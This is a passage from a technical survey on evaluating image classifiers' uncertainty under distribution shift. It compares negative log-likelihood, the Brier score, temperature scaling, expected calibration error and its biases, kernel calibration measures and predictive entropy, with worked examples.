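Measuring the two terms on real data is difficult because a network gives almost every image its own predictive distribution, and a frequency can't be computed from a single image. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) estimates the frequencies with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. Results from medical imaging suggest that measuring the terms separately is worthwhile, because the two kinds of loss don't always rise together. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical image networks, compared how much corruption reduced each network's ability to rank the classes with how much it worsened calibration, and found a correlation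 of 0.63 over 43 test cases. Some networks still ranked skin images well after corruption, although their probabilities had become much less accurate.

### A few confident errors

A single error can add an arbitrarily large amount to NLL. For a softmax network, the loss on a confident error is roughly the gap between the largest logit and the logit of the correct class, so a gap of 30 gives a loss of about 30. Far from the training data, the logits can move far apart, so NLL can rise well above $\ln K$.

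Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of one in a billion on 1% of its test images. Each of these images has an NLL of 20.7, and together they add 0.207 to the average, about two thirds of the clean NLL in the example above. Ovadia and colleagues list this as a drawback, saying that NLL "can over-emphasize tail probabilities", meaning probabilities very close to zero.

Whether NLL's sensitivity to extreme probabilities is a drawback depends on how people use the probabilities. The difference between a billion to one and a thousand to one matters a great deal to someone who accepts a bet at a billion to one because of a model's forecast. A postal sorting machine that sends every answer below 90% confidence to a clerk treats both forecasts the same, because both are above 90%. In that case, a steep NLL curve may mostly reflect how extreme a few wrong answers were, which has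 no effect on what happens to the envelopes. It therefore helps to check how much of a rise in NLL comes from the 1% of images with the highest loss.

Software settings can also affect the NLL. A very small probability may be rounded to zero, which would make the NLL infinite, so many programs replace zeros with a small constant. A constant of $10^{-7}$ caps the loss on any one example at about 16.1, and $10^{-15}$ caps it at about 34.5. Two papers that use different constants can therefore report different NLLs for the same predictions. Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids this problem.

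### The Brier score

The usual alternative is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared distance between the predictive distribution and the correct answer, where the correct answer has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p(k \mid x_i) - \mathbb{1}[y_i = k]\big)^2$$

The Brier score is also a strictly proper scoring rule, but its penalty is at most 2, reached when all the probability is on one wrong class. Ovadia and colleagues divide the sum of squared errors by the number of classes, which lowers the maximum to 0.2 for ten classes. Brier scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same formula.

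The Brier score has the same three components as NLL, with squared distances in place of logarithms. For the two models at 50% accuracy they are:

| Score and model | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, model A | 2.303 | 0.511 | 0.830 | 2.622 |
| NLL, model B | 2.303 | 0.511 | 0 | 1.792 |
| Brier, model A | 0.900 | 0.178 | 0.225 | 0.947 |
| Brier, model B | 0.900 | 0.178 | 0 | 0.722 |

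The total is uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. "Reliability" is an unfortunate name, since a larger value means worse calibration. On both scores, B does better than A, and A does worse than equal probabilities.

NLL rises much faster than the Brier score when a model becomes extremely confident in its wrong answers. If model A's confidence rises from 95% to 99.99% while its accuracy stays at 50%, its NLL more than doubles, from 2.622 to 5.704. Its Brier score rises only from 0.947 to 1.000, because the wrong answers were already close to the maximum Brier penalty.

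Lehmann and colleagues report a case in which an ensemble improved NLL but worsened the Brier score. They tested a deep ensemble of five classifiers on top of Prithvi, a network pretrained on satellite images. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, the ensemble's NLL was 3.29 lower than that of a single classifier, but its Brier score was 0.066 higher and its calibration error was also slightly higher. A likely explanation is that the single classifier gave the correct class almost no probability on many images. Raising that probability from one in a trillion to one in a million leaves the prediction wrong and hardly changes the image's Brier score, but it reduces the image's NLL from 27.6 to 13.8.

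The Brier score's limited penalty is a weakness for rare classes. Suppose a disease occurs in 1% of patients and a model always gives it a probability of 0.01%. This understates the risk a hundredfold but increases the expected Brier score by only 0.0002, while the expected NLL increases by 0.036.

Unlike NLL, the Brier score also depends on how a model distributes probability among the wrong classes. If the correct class has 40%, NLL is 0.916 whether the other 60% is all on one class or spread evenly over nine. The model predicts the wrong class in the first case, with a Brier score of 0.72, and the right class in the second, with a Brier score of 0.40. With more than two classes, the logarithm is essentially the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the correct class, so a version of NLL with a bounded penalty would either not be strictly proper or have to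 depend on the other probabilities too.

Either score helps guard against choosing a method that improves calibration by making predictions less informative. Resin re-examined an experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which histogram binning had achieved the lowest calibration error. This method groups similar probabilities and replaces each with the observed frequency in its group. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the miscalibration part of the Brier score by 86%. But it also made many different predictions identical, so the total Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. On CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 78% to 48%. The original comparison had reported neither accuracy nor a proper score. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* treats log loss (NLL) and the Brier score as its main results and calibration error as secondary, to avoid rewarding uninformative forecasts.

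### Comparing models at their best temperature

By 2020, many papers ranked methods by their log-likelihood on ordinary test data. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, found that such rankings could depend on the softmax temperature, which most papers left at 1. For example, they tested an ensemble of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with and without test-time augmentation, which averages the predictions for several altered copies of each image. Augmentation worsened the log-likelihood at a temperature of 1 but improved it when they fitted a temperature to each method.

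Under the decomposition, the extra averaging had made the forecasts more informative about the label but had also made the probabilities badly scaled, and fitting a single number, the temperature, corrected the scale. Ashukha and colleagues argue that a comparison should not penalise a method for an error so easy to remove. They also found that much of the apparent advantage of several Bayesian methods over ordinary networks disappeared once each had a fitted temperature.

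They therefore proposed the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood at the best temperature. Because the standard datasets have no separate validation set, they split the test set at random into two halves, fitted the temperature on each half and computed the score on the other, so that no image contributed to the temperature used to score it. They repeated this five times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of an unlucky split.

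The log-likelihood also correlated strongly with accuracy, above 0.86 across the models tested and above 0.95 once the log-likelihood was calibrated. The decomposition would suggest this, because fitting a temperature removes much of the calibration term, and the remaining entropy depends mostly on how often the model is right. For model B, whose calibration term is zero, accuracy determines the NLL completely. A model with a higher calibrated log-likelihood may therefore simply be more accurate, so a paper that reports the score as evidence of better uncertainty estimates needs to report accuracy alongside it.

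### The best temperature under shift

Ashukha and colleagues restricted their study to test data from the same source as the training data. In that setting, the temperature can in principle be fitted on either held-out training data or half of the test set without changing the result. Under shift, these two choices can give very different temperatures, and the choice changes what the score measures.

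Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated on clean images, so a temperature fitted there is 1 for both and leaves their scores at 50% accuracy unchanged, at 2.622 and 1.792. Refitting the temperature on labelled images from the shifted set would remove this difference, which the sweep was meant to detect. The logit of the predicted class is 5.14 higher than the others in model A and 2.20 higher in model B, so dividing A's logits by 2.34 turns its predictions into B's, and both models then score 1.792.

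In their sweeps, Lehmann et al. and Ovadia et al. fitted the temperature once on clean data, which tests what would happen in deployment. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that a temperature fitted this way can increase calibration error at the two highest severities.

The clean set used to fit the temperature has to be large enough to contain errors. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a unique best temperature exists if the model misclassifies at least one example in that set. If it classifies all of them correctly, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 100%. A digit classifier with 99% accuracy has about a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 clean images. A developer who fits a temperature on such a small set could therefore create the overconfidence that later appears in the sweep.

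Refitting the temperature at each severity gives a minimum estimate of how much miscalibration contributes to the NLL. Bröcker proves that no adjustment based only on the forecast can have a better expected score than the true frequencies given that forecast. The drop in expected NLL from refitting is therefore a lower bound on the calibration term. If refitting reduces the NLL from 2.6 to 1.8, at least 0.8 of the original score came from miscalibration. The rest may come from lost information, or from miscalibration that a single temperature cannot correct, such as the errors that all fall on "7".

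The refitted temperature also shows whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, which NLL alone does not. A value above 1 means that the model was too confident overall. For model A, the refitted temperature is 1.4 at 80% accuracy and 2.3 at 50%, and at 10% no finite value is high enough.

*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) applies this refitting to networks that classify the members of a graph, such as products linked by shared customers. In a simplified mathematical model, Bahi shows that adding noise to the inputs always makes a previously calibrated network overconfident, and that the best temperature rises linearly with the amount of noise.

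Bahi then compares the two choices on five real graphs with noisy inputs. Temperatures fitted on the original data left calibration errors of up to 0.206, while temperatures refitted with labels from the shifted data brought the error to 0.024 or below on every graph. Adjusting this single parameter was therefore enough to correct most of the error when those labels were available. Bahi also tried to choose the temperature without labels by estimating the accuracy on the shifted data. On a graph of Amazon products, the estimate was 81% when the true accuracy was 38%, and the calibration error rose from 0.085 to 0.432. A good score after refitting with labels is thus weak evidence of how a system will perform without them.

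Papers do not always make clear whether they fit the temperature on in-domain or shifted data. *Aggregating Soft Labels from Crowd Annotations Improves Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (2022) applies the calibrated log-likelihood to shifted data. It requires the temperature to come from in-domain data, but the procedure it lists fits the temperature on half of the test set. If the test set is shifted, that temperature is already adapted to the shift, and the resulting score is a poor measure of how overconfident the model would have been in use.

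Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, looked for a correction that needs no labels from the shifted data but still responds to unfamiliar inputs. They added a small number of unrelated photographs of textures to the clean data used for calibration, and tested this on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. For single networks, this improved calibration under shift most effectively, whichever calibration method they combined it with, but it often made calibration on ordinary data worse. They recommend leaving the extra images out for ensembles.

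A single temperature cannot fully correct a network that is slightly underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, because raising it reduces the overconfidence but worsens the underconfidence. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in ensembles by fitting two numbers. The first is an ordinary temperature applied to every network, and the second increases or reduces the disagreement between the networks. The second number has little effect where the networks already agree, but it can lower confidence considerably where they disagree, as they tend to on unfamiliar inputs. *JUCAL* chooses both numbers by minimising NLL on held-out data, and on text classification tasks this reduced test NLL by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods.

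## Expected calibration error as the shift grows

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured on a probability scale. Unlike negative log-likelihood (NLL), it does not account for lost information.

### From predictions to a single number

The calculation needs two facts about each test image: the probability that the model gave to its predicted class, and whether that class was correct. The first step is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and to put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, describe 15 bins of equal width as the most popular choice. Each bin then has a mean confidence and an accuracy, and ECE is the average absolute gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

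$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose a network classifies 100 tilted digits, each with a confidence of at least 0.4, and the bins are 0.2 wide.

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
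| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | +0.15 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13, so the network's confidence is off by 13 percentage points on average.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins as points, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In this example the points are (0.50, 0.60), (0.70, 0.60) and (0.95, 0.80). The model is underconfident in the first bin, whose point lies above the diagonal, and overconfident in the other two, whose points lie below it. The points don't show how many predictions each bin holds, so it helps to draw a histogram of the confidences underneath.

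Two widely read papers misprint the ECE formula by using the true class's probability instead of the predicted class's. Ovadia and colleagues sort predictions into bins by the true class's probability, and Ashukha and colleagues average that probability to get a bin's confidence. Both look like slips of notation, because the rest of Ovadia and colleagues' formula uses the predicted class, and Ashukha and colleagues describe ECE as a measure of the largest probability.

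Code that followed either formula literally would give wrong results. A ten-class model that always has 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time should have an ECE of zero. With the misprinted bins, all its correct predictions go into the top bin, where accuracy is 100%, and all its errors go into the bottom bin, where accuracy is zero. Confidence is 95% in both bins, so the result is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. With the misprinted confidence, the average probability of the true class, about 0.903, replaces the 95% confidence, and the result is 0.047.

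### Why ECE can fall while predictions get worse

Another hypothetical ten-class model, like models A and B, gives every image the same confidence and spreads both the remaining probability and its errors evenly over the other nine classes. On clean images, its accuracy is 86% and its confidence is 77%. Each step of a distortion lowers its accuracy by 16 percentage points and its confidence by 9.

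| Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 77% | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.738 |
| 70% | 68% | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.271 |
| 54% | 59% | +0.05 | 0.05 | 1.706 |
| 38% | 50% | +0.12 | 0.12 | 2.055 |

At the first step ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.02, so the model's confidence is closer to its accuracy on the distorted images than on the clean ones. NLL rises from 0.738 to 1.271 over the same step. All of that increase comes from lost information, since the miscalibration part of the NLL also falls, from 0.026 to 0.001.

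The model still does not handle the distortion well. Its confidence falls too slowly from the start, and only its initial underconfidence keeps the ECE from rising at the first step. By the third row, the model is overconfident. A plot of ECE alone would show a dip followed by a rise, but not the change from underconfidence to overconfidence. Some pretrained image networks start out underconfident and follow this pattern.

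The signed calibration gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set, shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average. In the table, it rises by 0.07 per step and crosses zero at an accuracy of about 65%. It needs no bins and can be estimated precisely. With 10,000 images and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the gap for this model is about 0.005.

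*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves that the calibration error is at least the absolute value of the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Binned ECE has the same lower bound and equals it when every bin errs in the same direction. For the 100 tilted digits, mean confidence is 0.83 and accuracy is 0.72, so the signed gap is +0.11. The ECE is slightly higher, at 0.13, because the lowest bin is underconfident.

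A model can have a signed gap of zero and still be miscalibrated. Suppose half of a model's predictions have 25% confidence and half have 75%. If each group's accuracy matches its confidence, the calibration error is zero. If the two accuracies are swapped, the calibration error is 0.5. The signed gap is zero in both cases, because mean confidence and overall accuracy are both 50%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves a related result: two test sets can have the same distribution of scores and the same loss of accuracy, yet have calibration errors of 0 and 0.5. Plotting the signed gap next to the ECE therefore gives more information than either alone.

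Some shifts leave the calibration error unchanged. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove the exact condition under covariate shift. Among all inputs to which a model gives the same predictive distribution, the class frequencies stay the same under the shift if and only if the average true probability of each class stays the same. In their example, the inputs move from mostly negative to mostly positive numbers, but the error does not change because the model and the true probabilities treat $x$ and $-x$ alike. Similarly, a photograph classifier that treats an image and its mirror image alike would have the same ECE on cars facing left and cars facing right. A flat ECE curve may therefore mean that the model adapted its confidence correctly or that the distortion did not affect anything the model relies on, and the accuracy curve helps to distinguish the two.

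### What ECE cannot detect

Heiss and colleagues describe a modification, which they call absurd, that replaces the probability of the predicted class with the model's average accuracy for every input and gives the other classes random smaller probabilities. The predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same and the ECE becomes zero, but the model's confidence is now the same for easy and hard inputs.

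Suppose a digit classifier sees equal numbers of clear and smudged digits. It is 99% confident on the clear ones and 61% confident on the smudged ones, and it is right exactly that often on each, so its ECE is zero. After the modification it is 80% confident on every digit, and its ECE is still zero. The postal machine with a 90% threshold would have sent only the smudged digits to a clerk before, but would now send every digit. The NLL does get worse, rising from 0.802 to 0.940 if the remaining probability and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes.

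A severity sweep makes this trick harder, because accuracy changes at every level and the developer would need labelled distorted images to track it. A constant confidence of 95% that matches the accuracy on clean images produces an ECE of 0.45 once accuracy has fallen to 50%. But a model that gives every class the same probability still has a low ECE, as it does with rotated digits. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) includes such a model in a comparison on CIFAR-10. It has an accuracy of 10% and a calibration error of zero, while a ResNet with an accuracy of 93.6% has an error of 0.100 on a version of ECE that covers the whole predictive distribution.

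Binning can hide errors. Suppose half the predictions in a bin from 0.80 to 0.867 have 81% confidence and are right 86% of the time, and the other half have 86% confidence and are right 81% of the time. Every prediction is off by five points, but the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 83.5%, so the gap between them is zero. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that the binned error is never higher than the true calibration error when there is enough data to ignore sampling noise. They also show that, for any set of bins, there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

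That construction is artificial, but Kumar and colleagues also found a substantial effect in a real network. They recalibrated VGG16, an older image network, on ImageNet with a method similar to temperature scaling, then measured its calibration error on 25,000 images with different numbers of bins. With 15 bins the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. Their main measure averages squared gaps, though they report similar findings for ECE.

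Finer bins cannot separate opposite errors that occur at the same confidence. A network may be 80% confident about both 4s and 1s, but right on 70% of the 4s and 90% of the 1s. Measuring calibration separately for each group solves this, and Moskvichev and Sejdinovic give a general definition that covers groupings from a single group of all inputs to a separate group for each input. In a sweep, the corruption type is an obvious grouping, since pooling the types can hide opposite errors.

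ECE also measures calibration only for the predicted class. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. A doctor needs the 10% to be accurate, but ECE depends only on the 50%. For the same reason, the model that incorrectly predicts 1 only when the digit is a 7 has an ECE of zero.

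### The bias from small bins

ECE is an average of absolute values, so chance errors increase it instead of cancelling out. To see by how much, take a bin of $n$ predictions that all have confidence $p$ and a true probability $p$ of being correct. The model is perfectly calibrated here, but the observed accuracy will rarely be exactly $p$. It varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

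For a reasonably large $n$, this variation is close to a normal distribution, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$ times its standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore about $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If 1,000 images are spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin has about 67, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected gap of about 0.05 in a bin where $p = 0.5$.

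The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at 0.5 and close to zero near 1, so the bias grows during a sweep as stronger distortion moves a well-behaved model's predictions from the top bin to the middle ones. Suppose a model remains perfectly calibrated throughout the sweep, and all 1,000 of its predictions on clean images have about 98% confidence. Its expected ECE on those images is 0.004. If a distortion spreads the predictions evenly over the nine bins between 0.4 and 1.0, the expected ECE rises by a factor of nearly nine, to 0.031. With 10,000 images it rises from 0.001 to 0.010, which is small compared with the errors of a badly overconfident network but large enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar ECE.

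The bias also differs between models, as Ashukha and colleagues point out for ECE in general. Sampling error adds little to the score of an overconfident network that keeps its predictions in the top bin, but more to the score of a network that correctly lowers its confidence. Chance errors also largely average out when the true gap in a bin is large, because they raise and lower the absolute value about equally. Roelofs and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the bias is most severe for perfectly calibrated models. The bias therefore tends to narrow the measured difference between a well-calibrated model and a poorly calibrated one.

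The simulations use made-up labels for which the true calibration error is known. In one, Roelofs and colleagues drew confidences resembling those of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, then randomly marked each prediction correct with probability equal to its confidence. The measured calibration error was systematically large on test sets of 200 images, although the true error was zero. A researcher can do the same at each level of shift by keeping the model's real confidences and drawing random labels from them. The average ECE of these simulated tests is the value expected under perfect calibration, and plotting it with the measured curve shows how much of a rise could be bias.

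Roelofs and colleagues also estimated how many images are needed to detect miscalibration with a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting an error of two percentage points took more than 10,000 images. With fewer than 500, only errors above ten points were reliably detectable. Many tests that use naturally collected images, or that compute ECE separately for many groups, have too few images to establish differences of one or two points.

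Using too few bins lets opposite errors cancel, which makes the ECE too low, while using too many leaves few predictions in each, which makes it too high. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper bounds on the bias for bins of equal width and of equal size, and uses them to find the number of bins that minimises it. Two papers can therefore report different ECEs for identical models because they used different numbers of bins or images.

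### Corrections and alternatives

The simplest correction is to use equal-mass bins, with edges chosen so that every bin contains the same number of predictions. On clean data, most confidences lie near 1, so equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin and leave very few in the lower ones. In the simulations of Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins gave a smaller bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator tested, though the advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where confidences are more spread out. As confidences change during a sweep, the edges have to change too to keep the counts equal, so the reliability diagrams at two severities will have different bins. Overconfidence and underconfidence within an equal-mass bin can still cancel.

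Debiased estimators subtract the expected contribution of chance. This is easiest with squared gaps, because the expected squared gap in a bin is exactly the true squared gap plus $p(1-p)/n$. The estimator that Kumar and colleagues analyse, which comes from meteorology, replaces the unknown $p$ with the observed accuracy:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

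Suppose a bin has 67 predictions with 50% confidence, of which 36 are correct. The squared gap is 0.0014 and the correction is 0.0038, so the bin contributes a negative amount. The observed gap is smaller than chance would typically produce, so it is not evidence of miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of images needed grows in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected estimator, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of bins for the debiased one, because the remaining errors in different bins partly cancel. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) applies the same correction class by class. On synthetic data with a true error of zero, the corrected estimates were closer to zero than the uncorrected ones.

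Absolute gaps have no equally exact correction, but Kumar and colleagues propose an approximate one. It treats each bin's accuracy as a draw from a normal distribution around the observed value, estimates the bias from many simulated draws and subtracts it. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) computes the average over draws with an integral, which is faster than simulating them. Both versions give a result in the same units as ordinary ECE.

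Roelofs and colleagues propose a way to choose the number of bins from the data. They start with two equal-mass bins and add more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They tested the resulting estimator by using it to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten networks. Their choice matched that of a more elaborate reference calculation for seven networks, compared with three when they used standard ECE. Their estimator had the least bias for simulated networks with realistic errors, but the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated ones.

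The rule assumes that more confident predictions are right more often and that any exception is due to chance. This is reasonable when the test data resemble the training data, but a strong shift can make this assumption false. A network that classifies a sideways 1 as a 7 with 99% confidence may be less accurate when its confidence is 99% than when it is 70%. The procedure would then stop at a small number of bins, and the calibration errors inside them could cancel.

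Smooth versions of ECE avoid sharp edges between bins. Suppose half of a model's predictions have 49.9% confidence and are all correct, and the other half have 50.1% confidence and are all wrong. With a bin edge at 50%, the ECE is 0.501. With the edge at 49% instead, all the predictions share one bin and the ECE is zero. A smooth measure averages over neighbouring confidences, with more weight on closer ones, so a tiny change in confidence or in an edge cannot have such a large effect. By that measure, this model would be almost calibrated, since changing every confidence to exactly 50% would calibrate it.

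Smoothed estimators require a smoothing width instead of a number of bins, and the width can be just as hard to choose. Roelofs and colleagues tested one that sets the width automatically. Of the estimators they compared, it had the smallest bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the largest for realistic ones. They think the automatic rule works better on the bell-shaped distributions its designers tested it on than on the skewed confidences of real networks. This is evidence against that rule, but not necessarily against smoothing in general.

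Class-wise error covers the classes that ECE ignores. For each class, it compares the predicted probabilities with how often the class occurs, for example by checking whether 10% of the images given a 10% probability of being a 7 are 7s. It then averages the errors over the classes. It would detect the model whose errors all fall on "7". With 1,000 classes, however, almost all the probabilities are close to zero, and these dominate the average. One variant therefore drops probabilities below a threshold and uses equal-mass bins, but Ashukha and colleagues found that its ranking of methods on CIFAR-100 changed with the threshold and the number of bins.

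The strictest standard requires the whole predictive distribution to match the observed frequencies. Of all images that receive 60% for "1", 30% for "7" and 10% for "4", 60% should be 1s, 30% should be 7s and 10% should be 4s. This standard soon becomes impractical to check by binning because the number of possible bins grows exponentially with the number of classes.

### A brightness sweep with kernel measures

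Moskvichev and Sejdinovic use a kernel instead of bins. The kernel is a function that measures how similar two predictive distributions are, and predictions contribute to the estimate according to that similarity. They compare a joint measure from earlier work with their own conditional measure. The joint measure depends on how often each predictive distribution occurs, while the conditional measure is meant to depend only on the outcomes when a given distribution is predicted.

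A small example from their appendix illustrates the difference. A model gives an event a probability of 30% for one kind of input and 60% for another, but the true probability is always 50%. If a share $p$ of the inputs is of the first kind, the average absolute error is $0.2p + 0.1(1-p)$. This error doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 as $p$ rises from 0 to 1, although the event's true probability after a prediction of 30% or 60% is still 50%. ECE and the joint measure respond to this change in the mix of inputs.

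Moskvichev and Sejdinovic changed the brightness of 1,000 ImageNet images from −50% to +50% in steps of 10%. They compared a ResNet with a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On the conditional measure, the ViT had a lower calibration error at every brightness, and the values for both networks hardly changed. On the joint measure, the network with the lower error varied with brightness. They did not compute ECE in this sweep because their version covers the whole predictive distribution and would need far too many bins for 1,000 classes.

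They regard the stable ranking as correct because they expected miscalibration to stay roughly constant as brightness changed. The sweep did not test this assumption independently. A measure that hardly changes could be reliable, or it could be insensitive to a real loss of calibration. The brightness corruption also barely lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10. A sweep with noise or heavy blur, where other evidence shows a growing gap between confidence and accuracy, would better test whether the conditional measure detects the failures these experiments are meant to find.

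The better measure also depends on the purpose. To check whether a model's "80%" still means 80% after a shift, it makes sense to exclude changes in the mix of inputs. But someone who has to use the model on foggy images gets predictions in the proportions that fog produces. If fog increases the share of badly calibrated predictions, the average calibration error for that user increases too, and ECE should reflect this.

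### Reasons to keep ECE

ECE is easier to interpret than NLL or the kernel measures. An ECE of 0.13 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 13 percentage points on average, and a reliability diagram shows at which confidence levels they differ. An NLL of 1.271 has no such direct meaning. The kernel measures are even harder to interpret. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic multiplied one by 10 and the other by 100 to make them similar in size to ECE in a table, and the joint measure typically shrinks as the number of classes grows.

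Ovadia and colleagues knew that trivial forecasts can reach an ECE of zero and that ECE is not the calibration term of any proper scoring rule. They included the metric anyway because it is popular and intuitive. Heiss and colleagues, among its sharper critics, agree that a very high ECE indicates inaccurate uncertainty estimates.

A high ECE is stronger evidence of miscalibration than a low ECE is of good calibration. On a large test set, sampling noise is small and binning can only lower the measured error, so an ECE of 0.30 means that the model's confidence is off by at least about 30 percentage points on average. An ECE of 0.02 can come from a well-calibrated model, from opposite errors that cancel, or from a forecast that is the same for every image. A rise in ECE from 0.02 to 0.30 as the shift grows is therefore fairly secure evidence of miscalibration, while a flat curve near zero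 is good evidence of calibration only if the accuracy, the signed gap and the NLL support it.

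## The distribution of predictive entropy on unfamiliar inputs

Unlike negative log-likelihood (NLL) and expected calibration error (ECE), predictive entropy needs no correct label. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

where a class with zero probability adds nothing. The entropy is zero if one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln K$ if all classes have equal probabilities. The table gives the values for ten classes when a model splits the remaining probability evenly over the other nine.

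| Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.078 |
| 90% | 0.545 |
| 50% | 1.792 |
| 10% | 2.303 |

Entropy is the average NLL a model would get if the classes occurred with the probabilities it states. Model A, which keeps its confidence at 95% throughout a sweep, has an entropy of 0.308 at every level, while its NLL rises to 2.622 at 50% accuracy. Entropy therefore measures how much doubt a model expresses, whether or not that doubt is justified.

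Predictive entropy depends on both the model's confidence and how it divides the remaining probability. At 50% confidence, the entropy is 1.792 if the other half is spread evenly over nine classes, but only 0.693 if it is all on one class. An entropy of 0.693 can also come from a confidence of about 86% with the rest spread evenly over nine classes. The maximum entropy is $\ln K$ for $K$ classes, which rises from 1.609 for five classes to 6.908 for 1,000, so researchers need to divide entropy by $\ln K$ before comparing datasets with different numbers of classes.

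### Building and reading an entropy CDF

The entropy CDF gives, for each value $h$, the share of inputs whose entropy is at or below $h$. With $N$ inputs, the curve rises by $1/N$ at each input's entropy. Suppose two digit classifiers, C and D, receive the same four letters. Model C's entropies are 0.08, 0.08, 2.30 and 2.30, and model D's are all 1.2. C's curve jumps from 0 to 0.5 at 0.08, stays flat until 2.30 and then jumps to 1. D's curve jumps from 0 to 1 at 1.2.

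The area above the curve, from zero to $\ln K$, is the mean entropy:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i = \int_0^{\ln K} \big(1 - F(h)\big)\,dh$$

Each input contributes a horizontal strip $1/N$ high and as wide as the input's entropy, and the strips together fill the area. For C the area is $0.08 + 0.5 \times 2.22 = 1.19$, and for D it is 1.20.

The models behave very differently even though their mean entropies are almost equal. Model C assigns half of the letters to a digit with about 99% confidence. If D splits the remaining probability evenly, its confidence is about 72% on every letter. A postal machine that accepts answers with confidence above 90% would accept two of C's four answers and none of D's. Mean confidence would be even more misleading than mean entropy, because it is about 55% for C and 72% for D, which makes C look more cautious.

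A curve that lies below another everywhere has fewer predictions under every entropy threshold, and so a higher mean entropy. The curves of C and D cross at 1.2, so their order depends on the threshold. For confident mistakes, the relevant comparison is near the left edge, where C is clearly worse. To the right of the crossing, C's curve is lower because C gives two letters almost equal probabilities, but this does not make up for its two confident errors.

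A confidence threshold corresponds approximately to a position on the entropy axis. With ten classes, every prediction with at least 90% confidence has an entropy of at most 0.545, and every prediction with entropy that low has at least about 76% confidence. The height of the curve at 0.545 therefore lies between the share of predictions with at least 90% confidence and the share with at least about 76%.

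### From histograms to curves

When they introduced deep ensembles, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and plotted separate histograms of predictive entropy for digits and for the letters of notMNIST. On digits, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both had low entropy, as they should. On letters, adding networks raised the ensembles' entropy much faster than adding samples raised dropout's. Dropout's histogram also kept a peak near zero, because it classified some letters as digits with near certainty.

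They found the same contrast when they trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. In a third experiment, they trained networks only on ImageNet's pictures of dogs, and larger ensembles were more uncertain about pictures of anything else.

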